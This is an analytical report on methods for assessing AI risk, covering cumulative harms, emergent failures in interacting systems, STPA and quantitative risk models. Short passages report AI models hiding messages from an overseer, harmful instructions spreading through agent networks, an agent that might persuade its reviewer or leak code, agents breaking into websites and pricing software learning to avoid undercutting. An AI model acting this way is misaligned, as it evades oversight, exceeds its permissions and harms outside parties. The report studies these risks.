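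Other studies have had mixed results. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement of workers, but employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. These studies suggest an effect on young people's first jobs in some countries, but they give much weaker support for an effect on white-collar work as a whole.

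A developer can record which work tasks people bring to its model, and Anthropic has published figures of this kind, but these records don't include jobs that employers decided not to advertise. Nobody files a complaint either, because the graduate who would have got such a job doesn't know that.

With dependence on chatbots, a developer could record much more. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice modes, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence and less contact with other people. But the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have used the chatbot more. Four weeks is also short for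 an effect that may take years to develop.

A chatbot company has the records to study this for longer, because the same person may use the same account for years. It could see whether someone's daily use is growing and whether they now ask about decisions they used to make alone. In the case of the 16-year-old who died by suicide, the pattern was in the company's own logs. The blind spot is structural in tests of single replies, but a company could avoid it by following its users over time, with suitable protection for their privacy. The company would still know little about users' lives offline or their use of other chatbots.

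### Slow routes to catastrophe

These examples are serious but far from existential. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that such harms could still combine into a catastrophe. She uses "decisive" risk for the familiar scenario in which a superintelligent system abruptly takes over or kills everyone. In "accumulative" risk, many smaller disruptions interact and weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock society would once have survived causes irreversible collapse. Her example combines manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, economic disruption and the erosion of trust and rights.

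Slow harms can make a later shock more severe, so an assessor who looked only at the final shock would learn little about what made it fatal. A cyberattack on power grids might cost $1 billion in a society with spare equipment and a trusted government, and many times more in a society without them. Assessors can therefore include slow harms in an ordinary risk estimate by raising the estimated severity of other events. A company that estimated the damage from a cyberattack in 2026 and never revised the figure would miss any increase caused by slow harms since then.

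The strongest objection to the accumulative risk hypothesis is that societies repair themselves. Suppose AI does 5 units of damage to public trust each year, and people repair 20% of the existing damage. The damage then levels off at 25 units, because 20% of 25 is 5. If they repair only 2% a year, it levels off at 250. Accumulation alone therefore doesn't imply collapse. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends on AI doing damage much faster than people repair it, or weakening their ability to repair it. Nobody has measured the rate of damage or the rate of repair. Critics can also say that her distinction between accumulative and decisive risk is blurred, since her accumulative scenario still needs a trigger, and that almost any social problem could fit her hypothesis.

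In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that develops slowly, without a sudden final event. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human interests, even if no AI system schemes against anyone. Changes in one area also speed up changes in the others. For instance, companies that earn more from AI can lobby for laws that favour AI, and those laws make human workers even less necessary.

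Many readers object that people would notice they were losing influence and use their own AI systems to resist. If everyone had a loyal and capable assistant, it could warn them and help them vote, bargain and organise. People would also still own companies and have the legal right to vote. This is a strong reply to the claim that disempowerment is likely by default. It is weaker where anyone who holds back alone would lose out to competitors. A company owner might still replace her staff despite her assistant's warning, because her competitors are replacing theirs. Past automation also made most people richer without taking away their vote, but those machines still needed many people to run them.

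Neither work shows that such a catastrophe is likely, but both give a reason to monitor slow changes. People might have lost much of their ability to reverse those changes by the time a single incident made the problem obvious.

### What happened in environmental law

American environmental law dealt with the same problem decades earlier. One new building does little damage to a marsh, but a thousand can destroy it. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 required federal agencies to study the effects of major projects but did not mention cumulative effects by name. In 1976 the Supreme Court said that agencies should consider related proposals together if they would have a combined effect on a region. In its 1978 rules, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality told agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and foreseeable actions,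 whoever was responsible for them. The council explained that serious damage could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions".

This approach is nearly the opposite of assessing marginal risk, because the assessor has to start from the total, but in practice agencies often didn't. McCold and Holman (1995) reviewed 89 environmental assessments from 1992, the short studies that agencies use to decide whether a project needs a full one. Only 35 mentioned cumulative impacts, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. Small projects usually get the short study, so the analysis was weakest where accumulation was most likely to go unnoticed. The sample is old and covers only half a year, but it shows that a legal duty to consider the total doesn't ensure that agencies have the data or make the effort.

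The duty has since become much weaker. The first Trump administration removed cumulative effects from the rules in 2020, and the Biden administration restored them in 2022. In 2025 the council withdrew all its rules under the act, including the government-wide definition of cumulative effects, leaving each agency to follow its own procedures. The act still requires agencies to study reasonably foreseeable effects, which can include cumulative ones. Also in 2025, the Supreme Court ruled that the agency reviewing a railway in Utah did not have to study the effects of separate projects, such as oil drilling that the railway might encourage.

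Water law offers a more practical model. Under the Clean Water Act, states calculate how much of a pollutant a damaged lake or river can take in a day and still meet quality standards, then divide that amount among the sources, so a factory doesn't have to assess the whole lake. But this works because phosphorus can be measured in kilograms, and no comparable unit exists for dependence or lost influence.

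### Who should keep count

Many people would conclude that governments should deal with slow harms to society, rather than companies assessing a model. A developer can't see the total harm, and it has a commercial interest in finding that its own share is small. Government statistical offices already measure employment, education and health. Voters can hold a government, but not a company's safety team, responsible for deciding how much disruption is acceptable.

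This is mostly right about measuring the harm itself. But statistical offices lack the companies' information about who uses AI, for what and for how long. Without it, a labour office can see that hiring has fallen but will struggle to separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates. The companies and the statistical offices would therefore both have to contribute.

| Possible harm | What companies could report | What public bodies could measure |
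|---|---|---|
| Overloaded scientific publishing | Papers written with each model, by month and field | Submissions, rejections and moderators' hours |
| Fewer first jobs | Work done with AI, by occupation | Vacancies and new hires, by occupation and age |
| Dependence | Hours of use per person, over years | Loneliness, and skills tested without AI |

No frontier AI law described here clearly requires companies to report figures such as hours of use. New York's financial regulator, which will enforce the RAISE Act, may consider additional reporting requirements, according to Cooley. But the law's focus on catastrophic risk could make it hard to justify a requirement to report hours of use.

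Public bodies would also need to start early and keep the baseline fixed. If nobody tests how well pupils write without AI in 2026, researchers can't recover that information in 2031. Surveys are also slow to detect gradual change. When two surveys are each accurate to within three percentage points, a difference between them of less than about four points could be due to chance. A decline of one point a year in a skill would therefore take four or five years to detect, and a developer might release 20 models in that time.

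## Emergent harms from interactions between systems

Examining each part of a system separately may reveal no sign of an emergent harm, because each part is harmless until it runs alongside the others. Cumulative harms are different in that each release or each user's records contain at least a small sign of them, and adding these up shows the total.

### How harmless parts do harm together

A tester usually checks a component by giving it inputs and seeing how it responds. Once the component is connected to others, they supply its inputs, which may include some the tester never tried. Even a tester who tried every possible input would still need to know which inputs the components will send one another, and that depends on how they are connected.

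*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that an AI system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for treating a test of one component as sufficient to assess the risk from a whole system or company.

Two simple rules can cause trouble when they interact. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes two sellers who offered new copies of an out-of-print biology book in 2011. Once a day, the first seller set its price to 0.9983 times the second's, to be slightly cheaper. The second then set its price to 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen suspects that the second seller had no copy and planned to buy the first seller's if an order came in, which would make a 27% mark-up reasonable.

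Each round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. If the second seller had started at $100, the prices would have risen like this:

| Day | Seller who undercuts | Seller who marks up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99.83 | $126.84 |
| 2 | $126.63 | $160.89 |
| 10 | $849 | $1,078 |
| 30 | $98,600 | $125,300 |
| 50 | $11.5 million | $14.6 million |

The real price peaked at $23,698,655.93. The next day the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed.

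Neither rule has a bug. If a tester entered $50 as the price of the other copy, the first program would charge about $49.92, as its owner wanted. Prices rise without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, and fall towards zero if it is below 1. Each seller had chosen only one multiplier, so neither could have found the problem by checking its own program more carefully. But either could have prevented it with a price cap, without knowing anything about the other's rule. Designers can therefore avoid some emergent harms by assuming that a component will sometimes receive absurd inputs.

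Many petrol stations in Germany began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues, who found that adoption raised margins by 9% at stations with local competitors and by 28% in markets with only two stations. In those markets, margins rose only if both stations had adopted the software. The programs had probably learned not to undercut each other.

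### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known general account of such failures in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of his work on the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He thought two properties make a system prone to them. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. The second is tight coupling. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, which applies the theory to aviation, describes coupling as how easily events in one part of a system spread to remote parts.

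Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in a system with both properties, however well people run it. He called them "normal" for this reason, not because they happen often. He also warned that extra safety devices can backfire because they add parts that can interact.

The booksellers' system was loosely coupled, because prices changed once a day and people had weeks to notice. If the programs had updated every second, the same 50 rounds would have taken less than a minute.

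In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. High-speed trading programs drove trading volume to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies concluded that these programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it. The crash is therefore better evidence that automated systems can spread a shock quickly than that they can create one.

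The main objection to Perrow, made in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), is that he was too pessimistic. In a related criticism, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) argues that the debate Perrow started confused reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, while a system is safe if it doesn't cause harm. Both pricing programs were perfectly reliable. If accidents came only from unreliable parts, a complex system would be bound to have one eventually, because no part is perfect. But if many accidents come from interactions that nobody has limited, engineers can look for them and limit them, for example with a price cap or a trading halt.

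Hopkins adds in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are ill-defined. Without an agreed way to measure coupling, assessors may be tempted to call a system tightly coupled only after it has had an accident. Perrow's two properties are still useful warning signs, and fast AI agents that act on one another's output would have both, but assessors can't use these properties to determine how likely an accident is.

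### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a hazard can look manageable when engineers assess it by itself. The plane's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. A high reading from a single sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

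According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" and above only "minor". This classification determined the safety requirements for the equipment, the pilots' procedures and their training.

Guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, allowed Boeing to base the classification on assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would easily recognise the problem, counter it with the normal controls, act immediately and follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. That procedure includes flipping two switches that cut off the stabiliser's motor.

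Boeing also had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the faults that could activate MCAS, such as a false sensor reading, so the pilots didn't get the other alerts that the same false reading would have set off.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157. In both cases, a false high reading from a sensor activated the MCAS software. The false reading also set off the captain's stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered it each time until the last few.

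On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They countered several of the movements, noticed what was happening and cut off the motor. When they switched it back on, the problem returned, so they cut it off again and adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. This shows that some pilots could handle the fault, as Boeing had assumed, but the NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from Boeing's assumptions. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots, and recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany such a fault.

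The 737 MAX is a good example of assessors testing people's response to a fault without the confusion that the fault would cause. This is a weaker but more common problem than a structural blind spot, since Boeing could have simulated the false sensor reading together with its alerts. The case is also not a pure example of emergent harm, because that false reading started both accidents. An AI company that relies on staff to stop a misbehaving agent could make the same mistake as Boeing if its drills use one clear alarm, when a real incident might set off dozens.

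### Evidence from AI agents

Hammond and colleagues divide failures among AI agents into three kinds. Agents that share a goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude. They also describe seven factors that can lead to these failures, including feedback loops and errors that spread through a network.

They ran an experiment to test the first kind of failure. One AI model described pictures of road scenes, and two versions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, decided what their vehicles should do. The team had trained one version on US driving rules, where drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, where they move left. Together, the two versions failed in 31 of 40 simulations, usually by not leaving a clear path. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Each specialised version was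 following its own country's rules, so it could have done very well in a test where everyone else followed the same rules.

The team built the clash into the experiment, so the result doesn't indicate how often real agents will fail to coordinate. It does show that training intended to make each agent better at its own job can make the pair worse.

In a second experiment, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, and the team tested how well it could still answer ten factual questions about each one. It answered about 96% correctly at first and less than 60% after the eighth rewrite. If the losses were spread evenly, each rewrite removed about 6% of the remaining correct answers, a loss that a tester checking single rewrites might have accepted. Some of the decline may have come from the model's difficulty in reading its own stylised text.

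Both experiments used models that are several generations old, and current ones would probably do better at such tasks. But Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as models improve. In one study they describe, one model tried to send another a hidden message without an equally capable overseer noticing. GPT-2 could not do this, while GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time and GPT-4 26%.

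Networks can also make a small weakness much more serious. In another study in the review, a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps grew only logarithmically with the size of the network. For example, if every infected agent infects one more in each round, the image reaches a million agents in about 20 rounds. Testing one agent would show that the image works, but not how far it would spread.

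Testing agents together is the obvious remedy, but twenty different agents can form more than a million different groups, so nobody can test them all. The starting conditions matter too. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *AGENT-RISK* that tests from a clean start mispredicted live runs in a shared workspace, where agents may have to work with whatever others have left behind.

### Too many vulnerabilities at once

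Emergent harm can involve institutions as well as AI agents. The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, issued a formal warning on 25 June titled *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). The board is concerned about attackers, but also about what happens if AI finds too many software flaws in a short time.

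In the past, researchers rarely found serious flaws in widely used software. When they did, they often gave the software's maker about 90 days to produce a patch before publishing the flaw. Banks test patches before installing them, because a bad patch can bring down a system that customers rely on. If AI finds many critical flaws at once, banks may have to choose between leaving some unpatched and testing patches less.

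Suppose a bank can test 50 critical patches a month and usually receives 40. If AI finds more software flaws and the number of patches rises to 60, the bank's backlog grows by ten a month and reaches 120 after a year. No part of this system has failed, since the AI found real flaws, the software companies fixed them, and the bank followed its own rules. A developer's test of its model's hacking skills would not reveal the problem, because the danger depends on how quickly banks can test patches.

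The backlog is more dangerous now that AI models can turn a known flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, while human experts used to need days or weeks. Shared software and suppliers add to the danger, because many banks could face the same choice in the same week. The harm would depend heavily on whether the failures coincide, as with the catastrophes that the MIT panel rated.

The board warns of what could happen but does not estimate how likely it is or how large the losses would be. It expects AI to strengthen defences too, but thinks attackers will probably gain more in the short to medium term. The European Central Bank has asked the large banks it supervises to draw up action plans for the threat by 31 October 2026.

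### System-theoretic process analysis

Engineers can use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find dangerous interactions before they cause an accident. Koessler and Schuett only "encouraged" AI companies to use it. In STPA, safety is a problem of control, and an accident results from a failure to keep the system within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages, which are easiest to follow with the 737 MAX as an example.

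In STPA, analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, such as the deaths of passengers. They then list the states of the whole system that could lead to those losses in bad conditions, such as a plane pointing down when its pilots can't raise the nose. They call these states hazards, a narrower use of the word than usual.

The second stage is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what. Arrows in one direction show commands, and arrows in the other show feedback. On the 737 MAX, the pilots and MCAS both command the stabiliser, and both depend on sensors for information about the plane. A fuller diagram would also include Boeing and the FAA.

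In the third stage, analysts go through every command and ask how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example from the 737 MAX |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The pilots don't cut off the stabiliser's motor |
| It comes in the wrong situation | MCAS pushes the nose down when the nose isn't too high |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The pilots cut off the motor only after the plane has become hard to level |
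| It lasts too long or not long enough | The pilots cut off the motor but switch it back on while the fault remains |

Flight data suggest that the Ethiopian Airlines crew cut off the motor and that it was on again about half a minute before the crash.

Finally, analysts look for the causes of each unsafe command. MCAS might push the nose down at the wrong time because of a false sensor reading. The pilots might act too late because other alerts distract them, or because the designers wrongly assumed that the problem would be obvious.

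Such a table is easy to fill in with hindsight, but its questions don't require anyone to think of a particular fault first. An analyst who had never considered a false sensor reading would still have had to ask when a nose-down command would be dangerous and what could cause one under those conditions.

### What STPA found in an AI company

Mylius applied the method to a hypothetical AI company whose own AI agent helps with research and might leak secret code. Other researchers had already published a sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) for this situation. Mylius listed 18 hazards, focused on one and traced four unsafe commands to their causes.

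Some of the causes were technical. For example, a bug might stop the agent's memory from resetting properly and go unnoticed because nothing checks that the reset worked. Others involved people and organisations. The agent might persuade a human reviewer that its work is trustworthy, or security staff might lack the authority to shut it down when research managers want to finish a project. The reviewer's mistake is an interaction in the strict sense, since it requires both an agent that can reach the reviewer and a reviewer who can be persuaded.

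Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods, such as workshops and discussions with experts, may miss. The evidence is modest because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so a longer analysis unsurprisingly found more. Mylius also doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these causes. A fairer test would give two teams the same system and the same amount of time, and let only one use STPA.

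Some evidence suggests that STPA takes a manageable amount of time. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in one of the company's services. Google's engineers estimated that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is the company's own judgment about what might have happened, but the pilot still weakens Koessler and Schuett's reservation about the time STPA takes.

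### Where STPA falls short

STPA doesn't produce probabilities. Mylius argues that numbers could mislead because there is little data on the worst AI risks. But a company that has found 18 hazards still has to decide which to deal with first, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Analysts also have to answer 120 questions for a diagram with 30 commands before they start looking for causes, and most of the answers will describe problems that are very unlikely or do little harm.

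Analysts also have to be able to draw the control structure. Inside a company, they can mostly do this by asking the right people. It is much harder when the system includes other companies' agents, because nobody outside those companies may know what commands their agents give or what information they act on. Either bookseller could have included its competitor's pricing program in its diagram, but not the multiplier that program used (0.9983 or 1.270589). The seller could still have asked what would happen if the competitor's price were absurd, and that might have led it to add a cap.

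Mylius left the internet outside the boundary of the system. This kept the analysis manageable, but an agent can break into other organisations' systems there, as OpenAI's agent did with the Medicare portal. An analyst can always draw a larger boundary, but the diagram will then have more boxes that nobody fully understands.

STPA is least suited to systems that nobody controls. Sometimes an analyst can use the diagram to spot a missing controller and identify who could take the role. Amazon could have limited the price of the book, and stock exchanges can halt trading in a crash. But when thousands of employers each hire slightly fewer graduates, or millions of people each ask a chatbot to make one more decision, no single command is unsafe. An analyst could add a regulator with the power to intervene, but the diagram would then show a proposed policy instead of the existing system.

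## What combining the methods adds and what it still misses

STPA can find dangerous interactions but gives no probabilities, and each of the five methods also lacks something that another can supply. For example, a scenario can describe a harm without measuring it, and a red team can measure how often a model misbehaves but not how much damage would follow. Combining the methods therefore makes sense, usually in a chain where each method uses the results of the previous one.

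### One risk through the chain

Suppose a company will accept at most $150 million of cyber damage a year from its new model. The company's scenario team considers that criminals could use the model for ransomware, but misses that the company's own agents could break into websites during ordinary tasks, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia.

| Stage | Ransomware | Break-ins by the company's agents |
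|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | The team writes a scenario | Nobody thinks of it |
| Threat modelling | Analysts split the attack into steps | No steps |
| Red-teaming | Testers measure how much the model helps with malware | No test |
| Delphi elicitation | Experts estimate the other steps and the damage | No question |
| Matrix or threshold | About $100 million a year | Nothing, which counts as $0 |

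The total has no term for the agents, which has the same effect as estimating their contribution at zero, even though nobody decided that they were harmless.

More work on the later stages can make the result worse. Suppose the experts first put ransomware damage at $50–200 million. The limit falls within this range, so the company delays the release and pays for more tests. A year later the range has narrowed to $90–110 million, and the company releases the model. If the agents' break-ins cause another $80 million of damage, the true total is about $180 million, which happened to be inside the first range but is outside the narrower one.

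The chain of methods misses less when analysts can use later findings to revise earlier steps. For example, a red team with an open brief might see an agent probing a website, and the analysts could then add a pathway and repeat the calculation. This feedback is probably the most valuable benefit of combining the methods, but companies' published frameworks hardly provide for it.

### The six-step method

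The most developed version of this chain comes from SaferAI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. In cybersecurity this gives about 560 combinations, which the researchers cut to a handful that are plausible, mostly familiar from past attacks, and likely to change with AI.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the steps of the attack and the damage.
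3. Estimate each of these without AI, mainly from historical records.
4. Pick an AI benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) as an indicator for each number.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task.
6. Have a computer draw many values from the experts' ranges and combine them into a distribution of yearly damage.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of them, the best AI models of October 2025 raised the expected damage, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. None of the four factors was the main cause in every scenario. Expected damage fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, partly because the estimators thought AI tools might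 slow skilled attackers down. They also gave narrower ranges than those in the no-AI baseline, which lowered the averages.

For eight of the nine scenarios, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five fictional experts. The researchers had invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted, which was enough for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds.

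In the one scenario that both the human experts and the AI assessed, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The risk model multiplies three such quantities, so if all three were 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower. The experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the AI's, and nobody knows which was closer to the truth.

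AI estimators can fill in thousands of numbers, and they may be good enough for identifying which numbers matter most. They are much weaker as independent evidence, because five roles played by one model share the same training data, and their agreement adds little support for an estimate. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, since the estimators are the same kind of system as the one under assessment. The SaferAI researchers themselves advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

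### A zero in the formula

The method's treatment of missing pathways is explicit. If any of several independent pathways is enough to cause a harm, the chance that it happens is:

P = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Each p is the chance that a listed pathway succeeds. The "leak" is the chance that the harm happens in a way the model leaves out. With two listed pathways at 10% each and no leak, P is 19%. A 10% leak raises P to 27%.

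SaferAI's researchers set the leak to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they have not included every pathway. An analyst can easily put the term back, but has little basis for choosing its value. The term covers only other routes to the same harm, so it would not help with a harm that nobody had listed. The researchers also exclude attacks of entirely new kinds, and do not claim that the method works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market.

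### Searching by what the system can do

Wisakanto and colleagues try to reduce such omissions by starting from the AI system instead of from chosen scenarios. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of an accident. Their version examines four kinds of "aspect": the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its "affordances" (such as tools and internet access), and the parts of society it could affect.

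For each aspect, assessors ask what harm would become possible if that aspect were as strong as it plausibly could be and everything else stayed the same. They consider harm from the system doing something dangerous well or something useful badly. They then trace pathways to harm, working forward from the system and backward from the damage, and place each pathway in broad bands of likelihood and severity.

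This would probably have helped the company in the example, because an assessor who reached "access to live websites" would have had to ask what an agent could do with it, without first imagining a criminal. The method also makes some gaps easier to notice than an unwritten scenario, because they appear as empty rows in the list of aspects.

Combining the methods still leaves blind spots. Wisakanto and colleagues say that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, and they describe their own list of hazards as "illustrative rather than comprehensive". For example, an assessor could look at web access and think only of leaked data. Considering improvements to one aspect at a time can also hide harms that arise only when several improve together. The method includes a separate check for interactions, but 30 aspects would give assessors 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three to consider. The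 list includes slow harms, under the parts of society they affect, but each pathway still ends in one band for likelihood and one for severity, which describe a slow harm as poorly as a cell in a risk matrix does.

### Connected steps, feedback and validation

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, usually without justification. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and in AI the two parameters are probably related in many of those pairs, since a system that is good at writing malware tends to be good at hiding it too.

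Treating the steps of an attack as independent can cause a large error. Suppose an attack has four steps and attackers succeed at each step half the time on average. If the steps are independent, about 6% of attacks succeed. But suppose half of the attackers have an AI model that gives them a 90% chance at every step, and the others have a 10% chance. The average at each step is still 50%, yet about 33% of attacks succeed. SaferAI's researchers avoid part of this problem by asking for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. They don't connect the number of attackers to the chance of success, though easier attacks would probably attract more people.

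Feedback is harder to include, partly because Bayesian networks have trouble with loops. SaferAI's nine models also leave out how defenders would respond to stronger attacks. Adding those responses would make the models more realistic but require more numbers that nobody has measured. Some workshop participants thought extra detail could give "a false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor.

Validation is the hardest problem. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Researchers can still test parts of a model, for instance by comparing its estimate for one step with the results of a trial in which novices attempt that step with and without AI. They can also check which assumptions change the model's overall estimate most, but neither test reveals a pathway to harm that the model omits.

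Workshop participants suggested that models built from selected scenarios may in effect give lower bounds on risk. This is true only if the estimates they include aren't too high, because an overestimate in one place can offset an omission in another. The history of nuclear power includes a dispute of this kind.

### The Reactor Safety Study

American regulators originally made reactors safe by requiring them to withstand a set of severe accidents, with conservative designs and several layers of protection, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. They did not know how likely a disaster was. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to find out in its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. His team worked out how equipment failures and operator mistakes could combine to melt a reactor's core, and then how many people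 the escaping radiation might kill. They estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

Critics attacked the calculations, and the commission asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead an outside review. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the general method but not how Rasmussen's team had used it. According to an NRC press release, their main findings were that the study had greatly understated its margins of error, that its authors had evaded some good criticisms, and that its summary was easy to misuse. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he had no reason to think the risk estimate itself was too high or too low and was sure only that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty.

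The commission accepted the review and told its staff to use the method with caution. Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

The accident revived interest in the study. According to an NRC history, Rasmussen's team had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant potential causes of a meltdown, while regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. The study's list of pathways to a meltdown was therefore useful even though its probabilities were doubtful.

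The accident suggests that the estimate was too low, but one accident is little evidence. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, so at one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one was about 2%. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report by the contractor Science Applications, Inc., argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high. It agreed with Lewis that the range of uncertainty was too narrow, and put the factor at 13.

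Later studies improved the method with better data, formal expert elicitation and wider ranges, and they added pathways. In 1990 the commission published a study of five plants, including the two that Rasmussen's team had analysed. At one of those two, fires contributed several times as much to the estimated risk of core damage as failures inside the plant's own systems. An assessor who left out fires would have missed most of that risk, however well they had measured the pumps and valves.

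The NRC now combines such probabilities with engineering judgment. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has objected that plant studies assume workers make far fewer mistakes than experience shows. But nuclear engineers could at least collect decades of data on the same kinds of pump, while an AI developer may replace its model several times a year.

### Unreasonable confidence

AI companies mostly don't publish probabilities that anyone could review in this way. Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published the essay as its authors' own views. Rogero also worked on the risk assessment method of Wisakanto and colleagues.

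Collman and colleagues argue that companies list dangers they can foresee, guard against those, and in effect treat everything else as safe. None of the five frameworks provides for estimating total risk, which includes risk from pathways nobody has thought of and from dangerous abilities that tests miss. Their best example is Anthropic's 2025 policy, in which the company said persuasion was not understood well enough to include in its commitments, but also promised a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed substantial risk. A poorly understood danger should still be included in the estimate, with a wide range.

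The frameworks they reviewed date from December 2023 to March 2025, and at least OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced theirs. The criticism about unlisted risks still applies widely, since all twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues did poorly on this.

Their remedy is more debatable. They want companies to publish a number for total risk, even if parts of it are guesses. This would let outsiders challenge a company's reasoning. But the Reactor Safety Study published its numbers too, and its summary reassured people more than the evidence justified. A company that announced a 0.1% risk of catastrophe might get the same undeserved trust.

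Defenders of partial models can answer that the alternative is usually unaided judgment, which also has omissions, but ones nobody can inspect. If a model predicts that AI will increase cyber damage tenfold and damage stays flat, people can find out which assumption was wrong, which they can't do with a prediction of "significant" harm. SaferAI's researchers also falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, and he objected to all three. But they tested only one reviewer, and only on whether he noticed wrong numbers, not missing pathways.

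An incomplete risk model is also more useful for choosing safeguards than for deciding whether to release an AI model. Two risk models may give different estimates of the total damage but show the same safeguard preventing the most, and a company can act on that. The release decision depends on the total, so an omission matters much more.

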